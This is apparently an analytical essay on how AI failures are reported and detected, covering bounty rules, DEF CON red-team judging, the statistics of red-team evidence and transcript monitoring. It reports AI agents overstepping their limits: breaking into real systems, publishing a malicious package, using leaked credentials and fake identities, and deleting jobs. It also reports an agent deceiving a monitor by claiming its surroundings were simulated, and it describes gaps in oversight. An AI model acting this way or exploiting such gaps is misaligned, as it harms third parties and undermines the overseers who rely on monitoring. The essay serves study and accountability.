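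Rewards also depend on the quality of the report. For a critical code injection flaw, Microsoft pays $30,000 for a high-quality report and $10,000 for a low-quality one. OpenAI's security bounty multiplies the reward for a good report. Both policies encourage clear evidence, but they also make intermittent faults less worth pursuing, because these take longer to document and are more likely to earn the lower reward.

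For safety problems, HackerOne suggests that the client define a forbidden result in advance, called a flag, and pay a fixed amount to anyone who produces it. HackerOne's example is $250 for a prompt that makes a model generate an image containing blood. This method avoids arguments about whether two different prompts exploit the same flaw, but it can only find failures that the client has already thought of.

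### Where excluded reports go

People can still report failures that a bounty excludes through other channels. Google has a feedback function, Microsoft accepts content problems through its researcher portal under the label "AI derived harm", and Anthropic provides an email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues. A company may therefore know about a failure even if nobody submitted a bounty report for it.

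The reply is much weaker as a defence of the public record. Kotsovinos and Flynn describe how Google's staff use the feedback but say nothing about publishing counts or examples. Microsoft's terms and Anthropic's policy don't commit either company to publishing anything from these routes. Content reports may well improve the models without giving outsiders any usable figures.

Private campaigns have even stricter terms. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5, a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions in a set. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* put every prompt, output, finding and communication under a non-disclosure agreement. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* had the same condition but used five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI made the campaign permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants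 still sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public depends on OpenAI to learn whether anyone succeeded and after how many attempts.

The campaigns also set a high threshold. A prompt that gets answers to four questions out of five earns at most a smaller, discretionary award. Anthropic set a similar condition when it offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased safety system. According to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, a jailbreak had to work consistently across many topics, and the company was interested in jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Publishing a count of attempts and successes would be much less dangerous than publishing a working prompt, but OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all findings.

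Companies mostly publish totals for their paid programmes. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts that year's rewards at over $17 million, shared by more than 700 researchers, and refers readers to a longer account of some high-impact bugs. Google's first hacking event devoted to AI, held in Tokyo that April, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. In October, Kotsovinos and Flynn put the total paid so far for AI-related issues at over $430,000. If that total includes the Tokyo event, most of it came from a single invitation-only gathering, and it reflects when Google holds such events at least as much as how secure its products are.

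Microsoft's totals have a similar weakness. The company paid over $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest year, compared with $17 million to 344 researchers the year before. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes part of the increase to a new policy that extended rewards to research outside the traditional programmes.

### How reviewers apply the rules

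The written rules leave a lot to judgement, and both Microsoft and OpenAI reserve discretion over rewards. The best evidence on how reviewers use that judgement comes from bug bounties for ordinary software. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,942 reports that finders and companies had chosen to disclose on HackerOne, drawn from 316 programmes. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 of them and rejected 1,400.

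That 86% acceptance rate comes from disclosed reports, which are a selected sample. At curl, whose programme is among the ten largest in the collection, about 5% of all incoming reports in early 2025 were genuine. The disclosed reports can show why reviewers reject submissions, but not how often. Private programmes, which the study could not include, may also work differently, and they could become more important. GitHub, for example, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

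Zheng and colleagues identified the reasons for rejecting the most common type of report, information disclosure. Some of the rejected reports described no fault, such as a "leak" of a file that was meant to be public. Others described something real that was already known, came from another company's software, had too little impact or resulted from a deliberate design choice. HackerOne labels reports "informative" when they contain useful information but require no security action. The study counts these as invalid, so an invalid report isn't always false. An AI failure could easily be classified the same way if reviewers agreed that it happened but saw nothing to patch.

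In a test of whether language models could predict the reviewers' decisions, GPT-5 identified only 28% of the rejected reports. Its overall accuracy was 82%, below the 86% it would have achieved by predicting that every report was accepted. For information disclosure reports, adding each company's list of covered products lowered accuracy from 78% to 70%. Adding similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections, raised the share of rejected reports that GPT-5 identified from 29% to 86%.

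This suggests that much of the real threshold for acceptance comes from reviewers' past decisions, which outsiders usually can't read. However, the lists in the test mostly named websites and apps, so they were much less informative than rules like OpenAI's, which describe the faults themselves.

The study also examined whether the reporter's reputation matters, using 259 pairs of reports with very similar text but different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs and the worse outcome in 25%. In the rest, the two reputations were equal. In one pair, two people submitted almost the same demonstration of a weakness that lets an attacker trick visitors into clicking on something hidden. Palo Alto Software accepted the report from the person with a reputation score of 8,342, while Kubernetes, a software project, marked the report from the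 person with a score of 44 as merely informative.

A second test used reports that a trained model had classified as invalid. Human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from reporters whose reputation was above the median and 31% of those from reporters below the median.

Zheng and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence of leniency towards trusted reporters. They may be right, but other explanations fit the data about as well. HackerOne adds seven points to a reporter's reputation for a resolved report and deducts five or ten for the worst rejections, so good outcomes raise reputations, even if high reputations may also lead to good outcomes. Experienced finders may also choose better targets or attach more convincing videos, which a comparison of text would miss. In the example, the two reports concerned different websites, and Kubernetes said that a hidden click on its site could not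 change anything sensitive. A cleaner test would have reviewers judge the same reports with the names removed.

If reviewers do give trusted reporters the benefit of the doubt, this would probably harm AI programmes more than conventional ones. Reporters with high scores earned them by finding security holes, but doctors, teachers and parents, who have no score, are often the people best placed to notice a chatbot's effect on a patient or a child.

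## Confidence: findings that must be reproducible or systematic

A rule that a failure must recur at least half the time, like the one OpenAI applies to hijacked agents, is stricter than it looks. Suppose a reviewer tries a reported failure ten times and accepts the report if the failure recurs at least five times. If each try fails independently with probability p, the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to k = 10

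where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k tries out of ten.

| True failure rate | Chance of acceptance | Failures in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.95 | 700,000 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 500,000 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 300,000 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 100,000 |

The reviewer would almost never accept the failure that occurs in 10% of attempts, even though it would happen about 100,000 times in a million attempts. The failure that occurs in 50% of attempts is five times as common but about 380 times as likely to be accepted. Even that failure, which exactly meets the rule, has a 38% chance of being rejected.

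Reviewers who check more carefully are less likely to accept intermittent failures. A reviewer who tried a hundred times and required fifty recurrences would accept a failure that occurs 30% of the time in only about two of 100,000 reviews. A hurried reviewer who tried three times and required two recurrences would accept a failure that occurs 10% of the time in nearly 3% of reviews, about seventeen times as often as a reviewer who tried ten times and required five.

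People could instead be allowed to report a failure however rarely it occurs, provided they properly measure how often it does. The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON exercise tried something similar.

### Two days of judging at DEF CON

A group called the AI Village ran the event, Generative Red Team 2. The 495 participants attacked OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful requests. Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation, acted as the vendor and judged the 200 reports. They paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Unusually for a bounty, the judges, the organisers and several participants all published accounts of it.

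The threshold was deliberately high. In 2023, participants had looked for single prompts that produced bad answers. In 2024, they had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce them, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the judges promised to pay for findings that changed the model's documentation, but ruled out small collections of jailbreaks.

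AI Village's *Rubric* set out three grades for each report. Significance measured whether the behaviour violated the model card and justified changing the card or the model. Consistency measured how the finding related to published evaluations, and participants did best by aiming for behaviour nobody had tested. Evidence covered how participants chose and modified their prompts and how many they ran.

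Participants who disputed a published test faced a higher standard of proof. For example, the card already included a test in which OLMo mostly refused to help with malware, so the judges planned to examine any contrary report more closely. This is reasonable if the published test was good, but it makes errors in a developer's own figures harder to correct than omissions.

Most reports failed the first check on significance, usually because they gave only a single example of a known kind of failure.

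According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, after half a day of this the panel raised the bounty for a report that required a change to the model card from $50 to $500. It also added a $50 tier for any single valid prompt that violated the card. The judges went back over every report and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. But people could produce jailbreaks in bulk, so at the end of Friday, the first day, the panel barred them from the $50 tier. From Saturday, a jailbreak could earn a bounty only as part of a demonstration of a more general failure, which still paid $500.

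### How two participants fared

McGregor and colleagues follow two people, "the security engineer" and "the policy researcher", through this process. The details match first-person accounts by Dustin Farley and by Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET.

In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley describes arriving with experience of reporting website faults but little knowledge of AI. When he submitted an early report, the judges asked which statement in the model card it contradicted and by how much his observed failure rate exceeded the stated one. He didn't know what a model card was. He earned several $50 bounties on the first day, mainly for jailbreaks, and then the rule changed. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results. The judges wanted more data, and paid him $500 after further revisions. One of his reports led them to add to the card that certain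 changes to a prompt could cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%.

Farley earned $2,350 in total, including $1,000 for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments. They recommend that programmes concentrate on systematic flaws but also give limited recognition to single examples. One of Farley's last reports earned nothing because he had left out the statistics and ran out of time to count the results, though nothing in his account suggests that the failure it described was less real than the others.

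CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report with a failure that needed no jailbreak. He told OLMo that he was a lawyer and asked it to summarize a nonexistent Nevada bill, and it supplied a summary and a bill number. He submitted eight similar prompts, with statistics showing that they usually worked, but the judges replied that he needed 20. After he wrote 12 more, they amended the model card to warn that the model might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified person.

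The extra prompts made it harder to attribute the result to a lucky choice of wording. But eight prompts had already shown that OLMo would invent legislation, and if a participant had given up after the judges' first reply, the card would not have changed. McGregor and colleagues link the finding to two real incidents in which lawyers submitted court documents containing case law that a chatbot had made up.

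Some observations didn't fit the rubric. In AI Village's *A series of firsts!*, another participant describes getting seven or eight answers in a single response, even to innocuous questions. Sometimes a refusal appeared beside an answer that broke the rules. The behavior did not clearly violate the model card, and the judges said they would look at it again after the event.

Judging each report separately can also hide systematic faults. While processing the reports, the panel discovered that the event's software used WildGuard more permissively than the panel had expected. When the filter flagged a request, the software asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter setup would have inserted a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports reflected it directly or indirectly. One jailbreak is weak evidence of a systematic fault, but many jailbreaks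 from different people may share a cause. The panel read every report and noticed the problem, but a programme that closed such reports at triage might not have.

### Why one failing prompt proves little

The organisers had good reasons to ask for statistics. Before the event, AI Village pointed out that a vendor can dismiss any single example as a fluke, since nobody expects a model to be right every time. According to the recap of the first day, if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a participant needs only about 100 guesses, on average, to find a failure. A patient tester can find a failing prompt for almost any model, so finding one is weak evidence of how often users will see a failure.

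McGregor and colleagues also warn that individual failures may reflect "sampling biases" rather than a flaw, since a tester may report only the wording that worked. At DEF CON the software logged every prompt, so the judges could check whether a tester had done this.

These are strong arguments against inferring a failure rate from a handful of jailbreaks, but weaker arguments for discarding the examples. A single log in which OLMo invents a bill proves that it can do so. Requiring the failure to recur tests how often it happens, and a reviewer who rejects a report because the failure is infrequent also discards evidence that it is possible.

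### How much a clean test proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures or one failure should change a reader's mind. The method compares two hypotheses. If the risk is elevated, each prompt has a probability pᵤ of producing a harmful answer. If it is acceptable, the probability is pₛ = r × pᵤ, where r is a fraction below 1. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, so the safer model produces harmful answers half as often.

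A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a result is if the risk is elevated than if it is acceptable. Multiplying a reader's prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. For a clean test of n prompts, the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a system with elevated risk responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts, and a system without it to 0.05%. A run with no harmful responses is then 0.77 times as likely from the first system as from the second. A reader who initially put the probability of elevated risk at 50% would lower it only to 44%.

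The same formula gives the size of test needed before a clean result cuts the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / [pᵤ × (1 − r)]

| Harm rate if risk is elevated | Prompts needed to halve the odds | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

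AdvBench is therefore large enough to provide good evidence about harms that occur 1% of the time, but much too small for harms a hundred times rarer. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, no clean test can halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

A test that better distinguishes risky models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. Suppose, as Kaur does, that a team of attackers would succeed 90% of the time against a risky model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign by that team would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These success rates are invented, though, and developers almost never report how often their attackers succeed against a model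 known to be dangerous.

The formulas also assume that the trials are independent, which helps to explain why the DEF CON judges asked for more prompts as well as more runs. Farley's overnight report contained 500 runs, with 25 for each prompt, and runs of the same prompt tend to come out alike. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. Farley's 500 runs would carry about as much information as 147 independent runs if the correlation were only 0.1, and as 38 if it were 0.5.

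### When the record loses a harm

If exactly one of the n answers is harmful, the likelihood ratio becomes

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹

In the example with 520 prompts and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for a single harm is 1.54, which raises the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 61%. The single harm is stronger evidence here than a test with no harms would have been.

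For more common harms, the clean test is stronger. The two results carry equal weight in opposite directions when Λ₁ = 1/Λ₀, which happens at a harm rate of approximately

p = ln(1/r) / [2n × (1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this crossing rate is 0.00133, or about one in 750. Below it, one observed harm is stronger evidence than no observed harms. At a rate of 1%, well above the crossing, a single harm in 520 prompts favours the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model would have produced about five.

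Now suppose the test did produce one genuine harm, but a reviewer could not reproduce it and recorded the test as clean. Dividing one formula by the other gives the size of the error:

Λ₁ / Λ₀ = (1/r) × (1 − pₛ) / (1 − pᵤ) ≈ 1/r

Leaving one harm out of the record understates the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about 1/r, which is two when r = 0.5. In the example, a reader would think the probability of elevated risk was 44% when it should be 61%. The number of prompts nearly cancels out of this factor, so a larger test would not reduce the error. Each further omitted harm multiplies the error by the same factor, so omitting three would understate the odds eightfold. If the question were whether the model was ten times safer (r = 0.1), omitting even one harm would distort the odds by a factor of ten.

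This applies only if the harm was genuine. In large tests, another language model usually acts as a judge and labels the answers, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the rate that such a test will record on average:

recorded rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, the judge will flag about 1.1% of answers, and roughly nine in ten of those flags will be false. Dropping one unchecked flag would then change the odds by only about 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a measured rate using the judge's error rates,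 estimated on answers that people have labelled.

Automated judges can be much less accurate than this. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 harmful. (The percentages printed beside the counts are reversed, but the paper's description of the scores supports the counts.) In one comparison, the attack that had looked most successful came last after a correction for false flags. The researchers left out answers that the judge had passed as safe, so the study provides no estimate of how many harmful answers the judge missed.

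A programme that records every flag could badly exaggerate the risk. The best remedy is for a person to read each flagged answer, because a reader can confirm that the harm was real without having to reproduce it.

### The failures that drop out

Requiring findings to be reproducible or systematic is most likely to exclude rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using jailbreaks. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, a newer relative of the model at DEF CON, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

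These increases are probably exaggerated, because the study used the same type of judge that flagged so many harmless answers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to a request. Even so, the number of samples can affect which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more with over a thousand samples per request.

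According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a test that runs each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of them, because the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. These reversals were less common at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, than at temperature one. A reviewer who reruns a reported prompt at zero to be careful may therefore miss a failure that users see at the product's normal setting.

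Other failures depend on context, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. They then estimated harm rates too low to count directly by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and reweighting the results. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was below one in a million. One rewording raised it to 19%. That was the worst of the 25, but a product with millions of users will receive many different wordings. Even at 19%, the failure would pass the ten-try check less than 3% of the time.

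Reviewers also exclude some contexts because they cannot assess them. Shea-Blymyer's first bounty at DEF CON was for a jailbreak that switched between languages. On the second day, according to CSET's account, the organisers required all submissions to be in English because the judges had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. The rule was practical for a small panel with two days to work, but before the event the judges had encouraged participants to look for groups that safety tests overlook, giving Māori people as an example. Under the new rule, participants could report how OLMo wrote about Māori people in English, but not how it behaved in the Māori language, even if it failed reliably.

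## Automated searches of model transcripts

The judges at DEF CON could read all 200 reports they received, but a developer searching its own records for failures has far too many to read. The transcript of an AI agent, which logs everything the agent read, wrote and did in one run, can contain two thousand actions, and a large developer may hold hundreds of millions of transcripts. Developers therefore search in stages. First, a filter that takes little compute picks out transcripts with some simple feature, such as a web address. A language model then reviews those and flags the ones that look like failures, and people read what it flags.

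Automated searches don't depend on anyone reporting a failure or being able to reproduce it, so they can find failures that happened once and that no user noticed. But they also apply thresholds for what counts as a finding.

### Four break-ins

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three break-ins.

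All three incidents happened in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target, then found and attacked a real company with almost the same name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

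Anthropic missed the earliest of these runs, from April, for about three months. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either, so a bug bounty or an incident database would probably never have received a report.

The count of three was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the records, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, staff came across this set while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth break-in, which nobody at Anthropic had noticed since it happened in January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented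 it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times, but also got into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information.

Even the best reviewer cannot find a failure in a transcript that was not searched. Readers of the July report could not tell that the pool of searched transcripts was incomplete.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training, tests unrelated to security, and helper agents started by other agents. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no other cases "of similar or worse severity".

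### What the wording leaves open

This is fairly good evidence that break-ins of this kind were rare in the searched records. It is weak evidence about milder cases, because Anthropic doesn't define the severity level or say how many lesser incidents the search turned up, so there could have been none or thousands. Claude got into a real system in all four incidents, so a failed attempt to get into one, or opening accounts under a false name, might count as milder.

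Severity also depends partly on luck. The internal research model stopped its attack on its own, but when Anthropic reran it from the same point, it continued the attack in most reruns. A near miss can therefore be as informative about a model's behaviour as a break-in, but a cut-off based on outcome would exclude it.

Mythos 5 repeatedly explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Milder examples include arguing that an action is technically within the rules when it plainly defeats their purpose. Anthropic reports that a classifier flagged this milder behaviour in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five recent models. Most of those episodes probably did no harm, but the figures suggest how common mild forms of a failure can be when severe forms are rare.

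### How thresholds rise with volume

Pass rates multiply here too. If a filter and then a reviewing model each catch 90% of the failures that reach them, the search finds 81% of all failures. If human readers then recognise only 90% of those, the total falls to 73%.

Developers could catch more incidents by telling the reviewing model to flag anything doubtful, but people would then have to spend much more time reading false alarms. A reviewer that wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 10,000 would produce 920 false alarms from 9.2 million transcripts. The four incidents came from seven runs, so people would read about 130 false alarms for every genuine case. At an hour per transcript, one person would need more than five months to read them all. Without the first filter, the same reviewer would produce about 48,000 false alarms from the full 481 million transcripts.

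The table shows the trade-off for a first filter that passes 90% of failures. The reviewer's catch rates are invented.

| Reviewer's false-alarm rate | False alarms from 9.2 million transcripts | Reviewer's catch rate | Caught by both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | 95% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | 90% | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92 | 60% | 54% |

False alarms grow with the number of transcripts, while the number of people who can read them usually grows much more slowly. A developer whose products become more popular will therefore tend to raise its threshold, losing the cases the reviewer was least sure about. Only about 50 cases a week reach human readers in Anthropic's routine monitoring of how its own staff and systems use Claude, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an account of a company document on the security blog ai.rud.is.

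Those readers also have to recognise the significance of what they see. A letter to Anthropic from US congressman Greg Casar's office cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May. Nobody escalated the matter, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly in late July.

### What a catch rate measures

To measure a catch rate, a developer needs a set of known failures. It can plant some, reuse past incidents or treat a better reviewer's verdicts as correct. None of these methods covers a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. A reviewer that misses every case of a chatbot encouraging emotional dependence could still have a measured catch rate of 95% if it was tested only on planted break-ins.

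Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a small test of its catch rate. But at the 95% confidence level, four out of four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 40%. The people who designed the search also knew what those incidents looked like.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude receives a short instruction after each of its responses to judge the safety of the conversation so far. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

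Those figures leave out any harmful conversation that both reviewers missed. The stronger classifier may well miss some, because Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If self-assessment correctly flagged a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison would presumably count that flag as a false alarm. The true catch rate could therefore be higher or lower than 78%.

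As a harder test, Anthropic ran several monitors on the first three break-ins to see which would have caught them. One monitor reviews transcripts after the event, mainly for sabotage. It would have flagged the Opus 4.7 incident but probably not the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's explanation that everything around it was simulated. It would have flagged the research model's break-in, but probably only because the model itself wrote about the harm.

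A monitor that reviews only a sample of traffic is more likely to miss incidents. Ai.rud.is places the cyber incidents in a type of traffic that Anthropic's monitor sampled at a rate of 0.2%. If the monitor chose individual actions at random, it would have seen about four of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 run and had roughly a 4% chance of flagging at least one. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents and is working on making it harder to mislead. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report.

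The problem probably affects more than one model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models from other developers also gave invalid justifications for harmful actions in simulated tests, and warned that this could make monitoring harder.

Some of the other monitors did better, but for reasons that make their results less impressive. The classifiers that stop customers from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents. The instructions would have triggered them near the start, because the exercise was itself a simulated attack. They would also block a harmless run of the same exercise, and Anthropic leaves them off in cyber tests because they flag so much. Its new monitors for escapes from test environments catch the incidents reliably, but Anthropic built them to detect this kind of behaviour.

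Anthropic's tests before release also did not reveal the problem. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Once staff knew what to look for, they searched the training records and found that in about one in 4,000 Mythos 5 training episodes, the model had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. It was right about that in training, so these episodes did no damage. They were already in the records before the break-in was discovered, but nobody had counted them.

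### Eleven months without flags

A count of zero flags can also mean that the detector was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap disclosed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

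According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. For eleven months, the contractors' traffic would have produced no flags no matter what they typed, and an analyst who used flags to measure misuse would have concluded that there was none.

Anthropic later had a model review the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate red teaming, the model flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If transcripts averaged a hundred exchanges each, there would have been about 1.3 million, and a model with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would have flagged about 130 harmless ones, more than twice the number actually flagged. Either the model was unusually accurate, its threshold was strict, or Anthropic had kept only some of the transcripts.

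Anthropic's main argument for low risk is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. This is a good argument, and it also makes the later review more convincing. A reviewer that caught only 20% of harmful transcripts would have a 99% chance of catching at least one in a series of twenty, if its misses were independent and Anthropic had kept all twenty transcripts. The review is much weaker evidence about someone who asked one or two dangerous questions.

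Ai.rud.is describes another incident from the same report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Automated monitoring did not cover the agent or the helper agents it started, and one of the helpers deleted a large number of computing jobs. People discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

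### A test by an outside institute

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off their developers' cyber safeguards. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports nine of 43. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

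Here too, no transcript monitor raised an alert. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then checked all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. AISI published its findings a week later, before Anthropic had reviewed the transcripts.

AISI reviewed every run of one test, so it could report a rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. Anthropic's July figures work out at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. These rates can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's pool covered many different tests and models, and AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI's runs were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents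 found and used.

The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic's July report covered cases in which Claude gained access to a real system, while AISI counted any action beyond the scope of the test, including failed attempts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. If AISI's most serious case had been among Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, a reviewer might have judged it milder than the four break-ins, in which case the public would not have heard about it.

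## Instructiveness: which red-team findings get written up

After a red team confirms that a failure is real, it still has to decide whether to write about it. Most teams find more failures than they have room to describe, so they pick a few and draw a lesson from each.

### From attempts to examples

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) condenses more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team into eight lessons and five case studies. The case studies show how the team's framework for describing attacks applies to a broad range of risks, which is a reason to choose cases that differ from one another.

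In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to break a group of agents that had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. The authors wanted each case to show a different mechanism, and say they were not trying to estimate failure rates.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise, run as a public competition. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Participants planted prompt injections in emails, files and web pages that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also gave its user no sign of what had happened. The short conference paper *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) covers three more public exercises, concentrating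 on how its authors ran them.

| Exercise | Failures found | Failures described | Stated basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | No total | 5 case studies | To illustrate a framework |
| Shapira and colleagues | At least 10 significant breaches and "numerous" serious failure modes | 11 case studies | Distinct mechanisms that arise from giving a model tools and autonomy |
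| Dziemian and colleagues | 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts | 2,679 in a restricted test set, 95 of them public | Up to nine per model and scenario; the public ones failed on all closed models |
| Kennedy and colleagues | No total | None individually | None |

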